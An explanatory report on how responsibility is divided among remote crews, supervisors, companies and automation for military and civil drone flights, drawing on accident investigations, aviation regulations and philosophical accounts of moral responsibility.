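# Responsibility for a military drone's actions when the pilot is on the ground

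## What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft?

A drone, or remotely piloted aircraft, is flown by a pilot who is not aboard. Armed forces use the larger ones mostly to watch the ground for hours at a time, and sometimes to attack targets there. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a typical example, is a propeller aircraft 36 feet long with a 66-foot wingspan, and it can carry four Hellfire missiles. At any given moment, a pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a control room that may be on another continent, and software does part of the flying.

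In a conventional aircraft, the obvious first candidate to answer for the flight is the captain, who sits on board, feels what the aircraft is doing and will probably die if things go badly enough. A drone also has a pilot in command with final authority over the flight, but that pilot shares the work with a second crew at the launch airfield, relief pilots, software and anyone else in the room or on the chat channel. With the work spread this widely, it takes some effort to identify who is answerable for a decision, meaning who must explain it and is open to blame, penalty or credit for it.

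### A nineteen-hour flight

On 31 August 2025, a Reaper drone was flying back to its base somewhere in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East. Its engine failed after 18 hours and 40 minutes of uneventful flight. Investigators then had to reconstruct who had been sitting where, so the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss is a good guide to the routine of such a flight.

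A Reaper sortie normally starts with a launch and recovery crew at an airfield within reach of the area of interest. The crew works from a local ground station (the room or shelter with the controls, screens and data links) and flies the aircraft through a radio antenna that has it in direct line of sight. Crew members are often civilians. Amentum, a contractor, maintains Reapers for the Air Force and also supplies launch pilots and sensor operators. The anthropologist M. C. Elish, who spent fourteen months among people who run or plan these operations, described the next step in *24/7* (Elish, 2018). The launch crew flies the aircraft to a set altitude, checks the systems, and passes control to a mission crew in the United States by chat message or telephone, a transfer called the handover.

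In August 2025, the mission crew was at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. Nineteen hours in the air is longer than anyone's shift, so people rotated through the seats. The night shift began with a group briefing on the weather, the area and the day's procedures. The pilot who gave it then worked at the supervisor's desk, while the sensor operator went to the ground station. The sensor operator had been there for eight hours when the trouble started. By then the mission was over and the Reaper was heading home. The day supervisor had just arrived to take over the desk when the pilot at the controls messaged to ask for a toilet break, and the night supervisor took the seat. The investigators wrote in one passage that the night supervisor received a changeover briefing first, but in another that it was unclear whether there had been one.

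The drone's engine failed at 14:03 Greenwich time, just after eight in the morning in South Dakota. The person flying it at the critical moment was filling in for a colleague who needed to use the toilet.

That colleague came back and stayed as a safety observer. Another came in to help with the radio and check that the crew was following the checklists. The engine controller tried two automatic restarts and the crew tried two more by hand, the second on their own initiative. All four failed. A liaison officer then told them to aim for a soft landing that would preserve the aircraft. The investigators wrote in their summary that the officer "directed" the crew, but a few pages later that the officer "advised" them, which leaves it unclear whether the officer or the crew made the decision. The crew changed the landing site several times to find flat ground away from populated areas. They lost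 the data link below 2,000 feet, and the landing gear collapsed on impact. The investigators traced the failure to a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit. If the engine had kept running, the crew would normally have handed the aircraft back to the launch crew, who would have landed it over their own radio link.

### The room and the link

Elish found that Reaper ground stations were dark, cold rooms about the size of a shipping container, with beige plastic, tangled power cords and software that looked several generations old. The pilot controls the aircraft and its weapons. The sensor operator, in the next seat, steers the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. They face at least six screens showing speed and altitude, video, maps, and the chat windows that connect them to everyone else. One pilot told Elish the setup felt like the "worst designed system in history".

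Elish writes that it takes 210 people to keep one round-the-clock operation going with four aircraft, 61 of them near the area of flight and 149 in the United States. Only 14 of the 210 are pilots, and 56 are intelligence analysts.

A command from South Dakota has to cross an ocean by satellite, and the picture showing its effect has to come back. Elish puts the total delay at three seconds. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the aviation researcher Alan Hobbs gives a more cautious figure of a second or more for a round trip by satellite, compared with perhaps a fifth of a second through a nearby ground antenna. The numbers presumably vary with the system and the route. Either satellite delay is too long for ordinary hand-flying, since delays of under a tenth of a second can spoil tasks that require a person to track something continuously. So the aircraft has to keep itself steady,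 and the pilot becomes a supervisor who tells it where to go.

The delay is also why launch crews exist, because landing by hand is risky when using video that is a second or more old.

Splitting the crew adds a risk when one station hands control to another. A pilot told Hobbs about a ground check in which the receiving station had its power set at 80 per cent and its parking brake off. When control switched over, the engine revved and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Air Force Times reported a worse case in Nevada, where a pilot who had just received a Reaper from the launch crew set the power too low for level flight and, busy with the handover checklist, missed the signs of a stall. The aircraft crashed. Hobbs also pointed out to Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, the oddity that a pilot can hand an aircraft to someone on another continent and go home while it is still in the air.

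### How the crew came to be in the United States

The aircraft's design did not require crews to work far away from it. The GNAT-750, forerunner of the Predator, could fly only 150 miles from its ground station because its radio needed a direct line of sight. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, engineers removed that limit in August 1995 by fitting satellite links to Predators in Europe. For years afterwards, Predator crews still travelled to the region with their aircraft.

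That changed in 2000, when the White House wanted Predators over Afghanistan to hunt for Osama bin Laden. Big Safari, an Air Force office that modifies aircraft quickly, got the job. According to a Mitchell Institute history of the Predator (2022), Big Safari put a launch crew in Uzbekistan and the flying crew in a third country more than 3,000 miles from Afghanistan, within the same satellite's beam. The consultant who devised the link called this "split operations". Flights began on 7 September 2000. Elish, following the journalist Richard Whittle, places the flying crew at Ramstein in Germany.

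Those aircraft were unarmed. Once the Air Force began fitting missiles, keeping the crew in Germany became a problem, because an American officer on German soil would be firing on people in a country with which the United States was not at war, as part of a covert operation. One idea was to install a separate trigger, which people called the "monkey switch". Air Force officers would do everything except press the button, which a CIA officer would do. Nobody seriously tested it. The same consultant instead found a way to bring the crew home, by running the signal from the satellite to an antenna in Europe and then under the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable. Other experts insisted that it would never work. Slides from the Mitchell Institute (2021) give the resulting distance between pilot and target as more than 6,000 miles. In an account also published by the Mitchell Institute (2021), a participant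 dated the return to Afghanistan to 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington. On 7 October a crew in a ground station in the CIA's car park fired the first missile.

The early reasons were legal and diplomatic, but the regular Air Force's were practical. General Hal Hornburg, who ran its Air Combat Command, approved "remote split operations" for Predator units in May 2002, and officers explained the benefits in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar* (2003). Of the 60 or so people that a Predator deployment needed, about two dozen could now stay at home. With four Predators over Iraq, that meant a hundred fewer people abroad, a reduction the magazine called modest. Commanders placed more value on being able to switch a crew in Nevada from one theatre to another at almost no notice. The crews, who had been deploying at some of the highest rates in the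 service, also got a rest from deployment.

Take-off and landing are now becoming remote too. The video *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover* (Garden, 2023) shows a crew in the United States launching and landing Reapers in Kuwait by satellite in July 2023. An autopilot does the take-off and landing. A human crew must still be there to ensure safety, according to *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force plans to end all manual take-offs and landings but has not set a date. Munguia noted in *SLR* that most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft, so the change will not take that task from them.

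### What the pilot loses, and gains

Most of the evidence on what pilots lose by leaving the aircraft comes from Hobbs and colleagues, who asked remote pilots in focus groups to recall a hazardous event or an error. This method doesn't show how common these incidents are, but it is still the best way to find out what the pilots miss.

- Motion. A remote pilot does not feel turbulence, buffeting or the aircraft levelling off. One pilot with a stuck throttle noticed only when the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude it was supposed to hold.
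- Sound. There is no engine note, no hail on the fuselage, no rush of wind in a dive.
- Smell, which in a cockpit can be the first sign of a fire.
- A wide field of view. Pilots compare the camera picture to looking through a soda straw. One pilot was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down.
- Immediate response, from the aircraft and also from other people. A pilot on a satellite link waits for a gap in the radio traffic, presses the button, and finds that the gap has closed.
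- A personal stake in survival. Hobbs calls this the lack of "shared fate" and asks whether it affects decisions. He leaves the question open.

It is hard to say how much the pilot's isolation contributes to accidents. In 2015 the Air Force lost 4.0 Reapers in accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. Uncertified components and missing backup systems account for some of that tenfold gap, and Hobbs does not claim to know how much is due to isolation.

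The benefits of moving the pilot to the ground are easier to overlook. A Reaper crew may have watched a place for hours before a strike, and the camera stays overhead afterwards while they assess the damage, whereas a fighter pilot flies on after dropping a bomb. The crew can also get help. In the August 2025 emergency, two extra people were soon helping, and the crew could let one of them handle the radio while they worked through the checklist. Crew members can also hand over the controls and take a break when tired. A pilot alone in the aircraft has neither option. A technician can even work on a faulty console during the flight, though Hobbs worries about what happens if the repair goes wrong.

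Having other people close by can cause problems for a remote pilot. One pilot told Hobbs that it is clear who is in command of a crewed aircraft, whereas with a drone several people feel responsible and many of them run to the ground station when something needs attention. In September 2023, a Reaper launched by a crew in Africa and flown by a crew in Ohio crashed into the sea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, investigators concluded that an inexperienced pilot had made errors and an overbearing supervisor had made them worse. Watching hours of video also causes boredom, and Hobbs cites a 2006 survey that found high levels of it among Predator pilots, along with chronic fatigue.

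### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about drones often misunderstand each other because "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, role, blameworthiness and liability. A person may have caused something, may have had a duty because of their job, may deserve moral blame or credit, or may be legally liable, and any of these can be true without the others.

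In a 2023 landing accident in Japan, control of a Reaper passed from its pilot to an onboard program and back within seconds. On 22 August, a launch and recovery crew at Kanoya Air Base took back control of the aircraft from its mission crew. The pilot planned an automatic landing but found the aircraft too high, landed it by hand without difficulty and pulled the throttle to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the radio link from the ground station broke. The onboard program applied full power and climbed away, as it is designed to do when the link breaks at high speed near the ground. But the throttle lever in the ground station was still at idle. When the link came back six seconds after lift-off, the lever's setting took effect, and the aircraft slowed and stalled. Eleven seconds later, the pilot pushed the throttle forward and pitched up steeply, which deepened the stall. The Reaper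 hit the runway 33 seconds after it had first touched down. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost the aircraft, which was worth $21.5 million.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on Kanoya named two causes of the accident, the broken radio link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure. The link cannot be held accountable for its part in the accident because it is not a person.

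Duty by role is the clearest of the four here. The pilot had to match the lever to what the program was doing, or switch off the ground transmitter so that the program kept control. The sensor operator had to look across and confirm the throttle and pitch settings. Crews go over these duties before every landing, and they would have applied even if the link had held. People can also have duties when they aren't operating the controls. In 2010 a student crew landed a Predator hard in California, an accident the U.S. Air Force attributed to low airspeed and probably gusts. The instructor crew supervising them also had duties during that landing.

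Blame is harder to assign. The Kanoya crew knew that the link had been giving trouble. They had a loud beep, a red warning and a sudden change in the camera picture, but missed what these meant. However, technicians had replaced an antenna twice and passed it both times, and the crew had only fifteen seconds between losing the link and getting it back. They could see that the aircraft was going around but did not realise that the lost-link program had taken over. It seems fair to blame them only a little for skipping a step they had rehearsed. The board did not have to decide how much blame they deserved, because its task was to find causes.

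The board did not settle liability either. A US statute bars anyone from using its opinion on the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case, or treating it as an admission of liability. The board must still preserve evidence for litigation and discipline, so a court can consider the facts but not the opinion. No damage to civilian property was reported at Kanoya, so there was no obvious outside claimant. Liability would be a different question where a company flies the aircraft. In January 2023 a contractor's crew lost a $16.1 million Air Force Reaper at Victorville, California, in an accident that Air Combat Command attributed to pilot error. A contract presumably determines who pays for that loss.

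The monkey switch makes more sense in these terms. It would have moved the last causal step to a CIA officer, and its proponents hoped the legal problem would move with it. The Air Force crew would have kept all their other duties, so it is hard to see why any of their moral responsibility should have moved to the officer.

### Three conditions for moral responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for responsibility that most philosophical accounts share: the person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act otherwise.

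Remote flight puts a link, a delay and a program between the pilot and the aircraft, so the pilot can lose influence over the aircraft for a while and then regain it, as happened at Kanoya. That loss does not by itself excuse the pilot for what happens in the gap. The position of an idle lever mattered because the link might come back. A remote pilot also has to plan for losing control, since the aircraft will then follow whatever route the crew last loaded. Hobbs reports one flight on which an out-of-date route would have taken the aircraft into terrain, but the next crew caught the error at the handover.

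A remote crew knows less about its aircraft and more about everything else. The pilots in South Dakota had data that no cockpit could match, but they did not know that mechanics had changed the engine three days earlier and that this was the first flight since. Most types of aircraft need a test flight after an engine change, but the Reaper does not. Crews also rely partly on other people for what they know about the ground. *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, a doctoral study by Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot, describes how dispersed crews pass on and transform the information they use to find and kill targets. If someone else gets that information wrong, the pilot may have the ordinary excuse of not being able to know about the mistake.

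The third condition, freedom, is the most contested in philosophy, and remote flight mostly makes a pilot's actions harder to excuse on this ground. Supervisors and liaison officers can limit a pilot's choices, and a failing engine leaves few of them. But a remote pilot is not in danger, and fear for one's life is among the better excuses for doing something terrible in a hurry. A pilot in South Dakota cannot plead that fear after putting a crippled aircraft down on a busy road, as a pilot aboard could if nothing else looked survivable.

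## Who is answerable in law for a flight with no one aboard?

On an ordinary flight in the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight and the "final authority" on how to conduct it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the breach in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. AOPA's *Who's the Boss*, a guide from the main American association of private pilots, compares this authority to that of a sea captain in the days of sail.

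The rule's wording does not require the pilot to be on board. A person in a room in South Dakota can have authority over an aircraft, and whoever has that authority is responsible for it. But the rule developed around captains who sat in the aircraft, and it is harder to apply when the captain is on the ground.

### What changes without a captain aboard

SKYbrary's *RPAS Pilot-in-Command* (2025) quotes a European definition under which an aeroplane's captain is responsible from the moment the aircraft is first ready to taxi until it has stopped and its engines are off. An airline captain can easily meet this requirement, since a captain who goes to the toilet is still on board and still in command. When the Reaper pilot in South Dakota went to the toilet in August 2025, a supervisor took the seat, and it isn't obvious whether command passed to the supervisor. Over the nineteen hours of the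 flight, command had to pass to somebody else at least once.

A captain aboard can also learn a lot by looking out of the window. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flying, decided in 2011 that a remote pilot would have the same duty as a captain to detect and avoid other aircraft, and that the aircraft and ground station must contain the technology to make this possible. So whether a remote pilot can meet the duty depends partly on equipment that someone else designed and bought. Pilots who fly by sight must also keep a set distance from clouds, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, warned in 2012 that a remote pilot may find that distance hard to judge.

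Under the American airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the captain is responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane. A Reaper carries no people, so its pilot's duty is mostly to people on the ground and in other aircraft. This makes the power to break flight rules in an emergency a little odd. If the crew in August 2025 had needed to break a rule to keep their crippled aircraft away from a town, they would have had as good a reason as any captain. Breaking a rule just to save the aircraft would be harder to justify, although section 91.3 does not define an emergency.

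People on the ground have long shared responsibility for airline flights. The FAA explained in the Federal Register that, on scheduled American services, a dispatcher is jointly responsible with the captain. The airline itself is responsible for operational control, which broadly means deciding whether a flight should start, continue or divert. So lawyers already had a model for dividing responsibility between the air and the ground, although with a drone everyone who shares that responsibility is on the ground.

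### The remote pilot in command

Civil regulators first responded by keeping the role of captain but allowing the captain to be on the ground. Most of the general American flight rules, including section 91.3, do not apply to small drones that fly under Part 107, as eCFR shows. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* created Part 107 in 2016, with its own version of section 91.3. That version requires a "remote pilot in command" who is directly responsible for the drone's operation, has final authority over it, and keeps the captain's emergency power.

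Unlike section 91.3, Part 107 also limits a remote pilot in command to one drone at a time and requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if control is lost for any reason.

This second duty addresses a remote pilot's possible excuse that nobody can be responsible for operating an aircraft that has stopped responding to commands. In September 2016, a small unmanned helicopter on a test flight near Ballina, Australia, lost its data link after about seven minutes. Thirty seconds later it switched to its "home" mode, flew in an unexpected direction and did not respond to the pilot's commands. Nobody found it, despite an extensive search. Under the American rule, a pilot in that position could no longer control the flight but would still be responsible for the preparations, including the home position set in the aircraft.

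The person in command need not be at the controls. Britain's civil regulator uses the term "RPAS commander" (RPAS means remotely piloted aircraft system) for someone who is responsible for a specific flight and supervises the person in direct control. SKYbrary describes complex missions on which one remote pilot flies, another stands by to take over, a third person works the sensors and the commander directs them all. The supervisor in South Dakota may therefore have been in command before taking the seat, or the absent pilot may have been in command throughout, depending on whom the unit had designated.

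ICAO has given the remote commander some duties that captains on board do not have. One is to terminate the flight immediately if events warrant it, which on some drones could mean deliberately destroying the aircraft. Another is to make sure that every handover follows the operator's procedures.

ICAO has written separate operating standards for international flights, in Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the organisation. These were due to apply from November 2026. They bind a pilot only through national law, and a government that cannot comply can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. Flights still need permission from each country on the route. The standards apply only to civil operators, so they exclude most of the drones this report covers.

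### Military drones and the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. An Air Force Reaper is a state aircraft, and so was the American border-patrol drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. An aircraft's status depends on the service in which it is used, so a Reaper does not become a civil aircraft when a contractor flies it.

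Under the treaty, governments agreed to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they make rules for their state aircraft. This duty belongs to the government, so if a military drone endangers an airliner over the ocean, other countries can complain under the treaty to the government that sent it. The pilot answers to the pilot's own service.

In practice, the duty still falls on the crew. American air traffic controllers use "due regard" for a phase of flight in which the commander of a state aircraft takes over responsibility for keeping it away from all other aircraft. This is much easier for a fighter pilot with a radar and a view through the canopy than for a drone crew with a narrow camera view.

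EUROCONTROL's 2012 specifications set out what a military remote pilot would have to do on flights outside reserved airspace. Air traffic control would have the first responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, followed by the pilot in command, and an automatic system on the drone would be the last resort against a collision. Where the pilot was responsible for separation, the drone would have to stay at least half a nautical mile horizontally or 500 feet vertically from other aircraft, whether or not a warning system had prompted the pilot. The pilot should be able to intervene at all times. If the link broke, the pilot would lose control of the drone but would still have to tell air traffic control as soon as possible and explain what the aircraft was going to do.

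Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, a country must give special authorisation before anyone flies an aircraft "without a pilot" over its territory, and governments must ensure that such flights do not endanger civil aircraft. ICAO takes "without a pilot" to mean without a pilot in command on board, so a civil drone counts as pilotless under the treaty even if it has a full licensed crew on the ground. Article 8 does not apply to military drones, because the Convention as a whole does not, but they still need permission because Article 3 separately bars any state aircraft from flying over another country without authorisation.

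In US airspace, the division between civil and military rules is less clear. Section 91.3 applies to "an aircraft", while some neighbouring sections apply only to "a civil aircraft", and the FAA expects government aircraft to obey the general rules that are not limited to civil aircraft. A Reaper crossing civil airspace in California therefore probably has a pilot in command under both the federal regulations and the Air Force's own.

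The Air Force's flight rules closely follow the civil idea. Each flight has a designated pilot in command, who has the final say over the operation of the aircraft, whatever the rank of anyone else involved. This is why it matters whether the liaison officer in August 2025 "directed" the crew to try for a soft landing or "advised" them to. If the officer directed them, someone other than the pilot in command was deciding how to operate the aircraft. But military pilots must also obey lawful orders, and a headquarters can order a mission to start, move or stop. These orders limit the pilot's final authority, and when something goes wrong it may be hard to tell where that authority ends.

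### What makes a drone a military aircraft

In wartime, the law also covers who commands the aircraft. The HPCR Manual (2009) is a restatement of the law of air and missile warfare by experts whom Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research brought together. To count as a military aircraft under the manual, an aircraft must be operated by the armed forces of a state, carry that state's military markings, be commanded by a member of the armed forces, and be "controlled, manned or preprogrammed by a crew subject to regular armed forces discipline".

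The manual is not a treaty, but the last condition shows how experts adapted the older idea of a military crew to drones. The draft Hague Rules of 1923 would have required a military commander and an exclusively military crew. The HPCR wording allows the crew to control the aircraft from a distance or program it beforehand to fly on its own. Either way, the aircraft must still be linked to people whom a military hierarchy can punish.

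Civilian launch crews complicate a drone's status as a military aircraft, because a contractor's pilot, who is not a member of the armed forces, may be in charge of a Reaper for the first half-hour of its flight. One solution is to read "command" as referring to the officer who runs the operation rather than the pilot in command. The discipline requirement may be met because Congress extended American military law in 2006 to civilians who accompany the forces in a contingency operation. The problem is limited because military status matters most during attacks, which the manual reserves for military aircraft, and a uniformed crew has usually taken over by then. That status does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful or who is liable if it isn't.

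### A handover, minute by minute

The idea of a single pilot in command is hardest to apply during a handover. Suppose a launch crew near the war is passing control of a Reaper to a mission crew in Nevada. The timings here are invented, but the steps are typical and the mistakes have happened.

- Minute 0. The launch pilot levels off, checks the aircraft's systems and messages Nevada. The launch pilot is in command, and nobody would dispute it.
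- Minute 2. The mission pilot sets the throttle and other controls in the Nevada ground station. This pilot has no authority over the aircraft yet, but can already make the mistake that crashes it, because these settings will take effect when control switches over. That is how the aircraft in Hobbs's ground check came to jump its chocks.
- Minute 4. The launch pilot goes through the aircraft's position, fuel and faults, and the route it will fly if the link breaks. The launch pilot is still in command and, under ICAO's guidance for civil operators, would be the one who must ensure that the handover follows the manual.
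- Minute 6. The mission pilot accepts the aircraft by voice or chat, and the Nevada link takes over. Command passes at this point. But the acceptance and the switch are two events, perhaps several seconds apart.
- Minute 7. The mission pilot is flying and still working through the checklist. This pilot is now in command on any sensible reading. The stall and crash in Nevada happened at this stage.
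- Minute 10. The mission crew confirms that everything works, and the launch crew leaves.

The doubt is mostly about minute 6. Section 91.3 gives "the" pilot in command final authority, but it contains no test for deciding who that is during a handover between two qualified pilots. If command passes with the spoken handover, the mission pilot may briefly be responsible for an aircraft that only the launch pilot can fly. If it passes with the control link, an accidental input could transfer command to someone who has not agreed to take it. Deciding beforehand which event transfers command matters more than which event is chosen, and a written procedure can settle this by specifying one and requiring both crews to log it.

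If the link breaks during those few seconds, the lost-link route will normally be the one the launch crew loaded. It seems fair to hold the launch pilot responsible for that route until the mission pilot has had a real chance to check it. After that, both pilots may be responsible, because handing over command does not cancel the launch pilot's responsibility for earlier decisions.

The person in command of a drone sometimes has a duty to hand control to its software. In August 2021, a workstation froze 14 hours into the flight of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. According to Marchbank, the aircraft had a program for returning to base after such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the ground link, which left the aircraft too high on its approach. It tried to go around, missed the runway and crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Investigators found that it would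 have come down on a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. The pilot was in command throughout and should have let the software fly the aircraft.

Hobbs suggests borrowing the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule for handovers between people. Airline crews avoid all unnecessary talk and interruption below 10,000 feet. A ground station could do the same whenever control changes hands, which would at least keep managers from "putting their oar in", in Marchbank's phrase, while two pilots work out which of them is in charge.

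### A company in place of a captain

In August 2025, the FAA proposed dropping the pilot in command for one large class of civil drones. *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), usually called Part 108 after its main component, would allow routine flights without anyone on the ground keeping the drone in sight. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying no higher than 400 feet, for jobs such as delivering parcels and spraying crops.

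Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day that the FAA had missed the deadline. The rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Everything below therefore describes the proposal, and the final text may differ.

Part 108 would replace the pilot with two new jobs. An operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, according to passages quoted by DroneXL (2025). The wording is almost identical to that of section 91.3, but it applies to a fleet. Where the manufacturer's instructions require one, a flight coordinator would monitor flights and intervene if necessary. Coordinators would have buttons or a touchscreen for simple commands, such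 as a change of height or heading. The proposal would rule out designs that depend on a stick, yoke or throttle. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

The FAA describes a "corporate responsibility model" that moves certain responsibilities from individuals to organisations. It reasons that software does the flying and no responsible person is aboard to take over. There is a good case for the change, because a company chooses the aircraft, trains the staff and decides how many flights to run. A coordinator with no manual controls would make a poor final authority, and it would be unfair to blame them for a decision that only the software could have made.

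Supporters also point out that the present system suits companies badly. Under Part 107, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this is a serious limitation when a disaster area stretches for dozens of miles. According to DRONELIFE, a company's waivers had to be in one employee's name, which made that person responsible and liable for all of the company's flights.

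Unions, pilots and some in the drone industry object to removing the remote pilot. The drone company DroneUp considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established certification standards. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025), a letter from a coalition of 39 unions, challenges the FAA's reasoning. The unions argue that the absence of a pilot on board is no reason to drop the certificate, because many of a pilot's responsibilities remain with the remote operator in some form. They also object that coordinators would need only five hours of experience, all of which could be training flights, while comparable airline and charter rules require at least 25 hours of commercial flying with a check pilot.

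The unions have a strong argument about certificates. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, and pilots know it. Under Part 108, a careless coordinator would have no certificate to lose, so the FAA would have to act mainly against the company. Companies would have to record who was assigned to each flight, but they would also decide whether those people were fit for the job, and they have a commercial interest in making deliveries. A regulator can hold both a company and an individual responsible, as the FAA does with American airlines, which are responsible for operational control but still put a certificated captain on every flight.

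Part 108 would also move some responsibility to people outside the company. At present, drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to the drone in many places, with exceptions around airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. AOPA (2025), in its comments to the FAA, objects that these aircraft's pilots often could not carry out this duty. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled how likely pilots near airports were to see a small drone in time. The probability was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for drones like those hobbyists fly. AOPA wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting, and their operators to pay for the equipment.

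## Which flight decisions are the crew's and which are the automation's?

The FAA justifies dropping the pilot in command on the grounds that software does the flying. Military drones vary in how much of the flying their software does. The US Air Force has flown two large types with very different controls, the Reaper and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, and has put a pilot in charge of both.

### Stick and throttle, or keyboard and mouse

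A Reaper pilot has a joystick and a throttle lever, as pilots of the now-retired Predator did. The pilot can switch on an autopilot, but "you do fly the aircraft", an interviewee named Klein told Aviation Today (2017).

Global Hawk pilots mostly don't steer the aircraft directly. Planners load the whole flight beforehand, and a pilot who wants to depart from the plan clicks on a new height, heading or waypoint (a point on the route). Ed Walby of Northrop Grumman, which builds the aircraft, said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Ground control stations* (2010) that the pilot commands changes by mouse and keyboard while onboard computers move the control surfaces. The Air Force calls both the Global Hawk and the Reaper "remotely piloted aircraft". In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), the defence analyst Scharre thinks the name suits the Reaper but is "a bit murkier" for the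 Global Hawk.

| Decision | Reaper | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Launch pilot by hand, or an autopilot on the newer satellite launches | Software, once the crew starts it |
| Route | Pilot steers or sets the autopilot | Planners load it, and the pilot can change it |
| Altitude | Pilot chooses, and the autopilot can hold it | The loaded plan sets it, and the pilot can override it |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Pilot, with air traffic control | Pilot, with air traffic control |
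| Landing | Launch pilot by hand, or increasingly an autopilot | Software, though the pilot can order a go-around or block an automatic one |
| Weapon release | Pilot fires, and the sensor operator guides the missile | None carried |

The biggest differences are at take-off and landing. On a manual take-off, a Reaper pilot has to lift the nose at a set speed, and the crew can miss the moment. In one case described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the sensor operator did not notice the aircraft reaching that speed, 78 knots, and then called for an abort when a warning appeared. The Reaper left the ground anyway but never got above 18 feet. The pilot told the sensor operator to cut the link, and the aircraft hit the runway and veered off it.

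A Global Hawk lands itself, but the pilot decides whether to let it break off the approach automatically. Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, who flew F-16s before commanding a NATO unit that operates the RQ-4D, a Global Hawk derivative, describes this decision in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (2021). The aircraft is programmed to break off if its sensors indicate a poor navigation fix, a bad approach angle or a fuel imbalance. That rule is usually a good one, but it is dangerous in icing conditions because the aircraft would climb back into the ice and perhaps circle there. The pilot's main contribution to such a landing is to recognize that the rule doesn't suit the weather and switch it off.

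Cantwell also says that the RQ-4D's software does not track borders, threats, fuel or failing systems. Engineers could automate more of this tracking, but every new sensor or connection costs millions of dollars to build and certify as airworthy, and using a person is often cheaper. The crew therefore makes some decisions only because nobody has paid to automate them.

A pilot's mistakes are no less serious when the pilot flies by mouse. In the Grand Forks crash, a second pilot and an instructor took control of the Global Hawk from another station after the first pilot had finally cut the link. They needed to send the aircraft a new route, but the second pilot sent a command that changed only its altitude, which left it about 4,000 feet too high at the last checkpoint before the runway. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, neither of them noticed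 the height or knew that the program required a new route once the aircraft had passed that checkpoint a second time. The software began the landing anyway and flew the aircraft into a field 6.8 miles north of the runway.

Investigators blamed the second pilot's commands and the instructor's failure to correct them. The British aviation safety charity CHIRP drew a lesson about training in its *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, saying that the crew increasingly failed to keep up with the aircraft because they did not understand its control logic.

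### The ten-level scale

Engineers have been trying to measure this division of labour since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the form that people usually quote, it runs like this:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
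3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

A single number is too crude to describe how automated most machines are. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a Global Hawk approach, software does all four unless the pilot intervenes. If the pilot blocks the automatic go-around because of ice, the pilot takes over part of choosing the action and the software still does the rest.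 In a Reaper strike, the pilot chooses to fire, but the missile steers itself towards the laser spot.

A pilot may choose freely among options that software has already filtered. The pilot is then responsible for the choice, but someone else may be responsible for the filtering, which people tend to overlook because they ask only about the choice.

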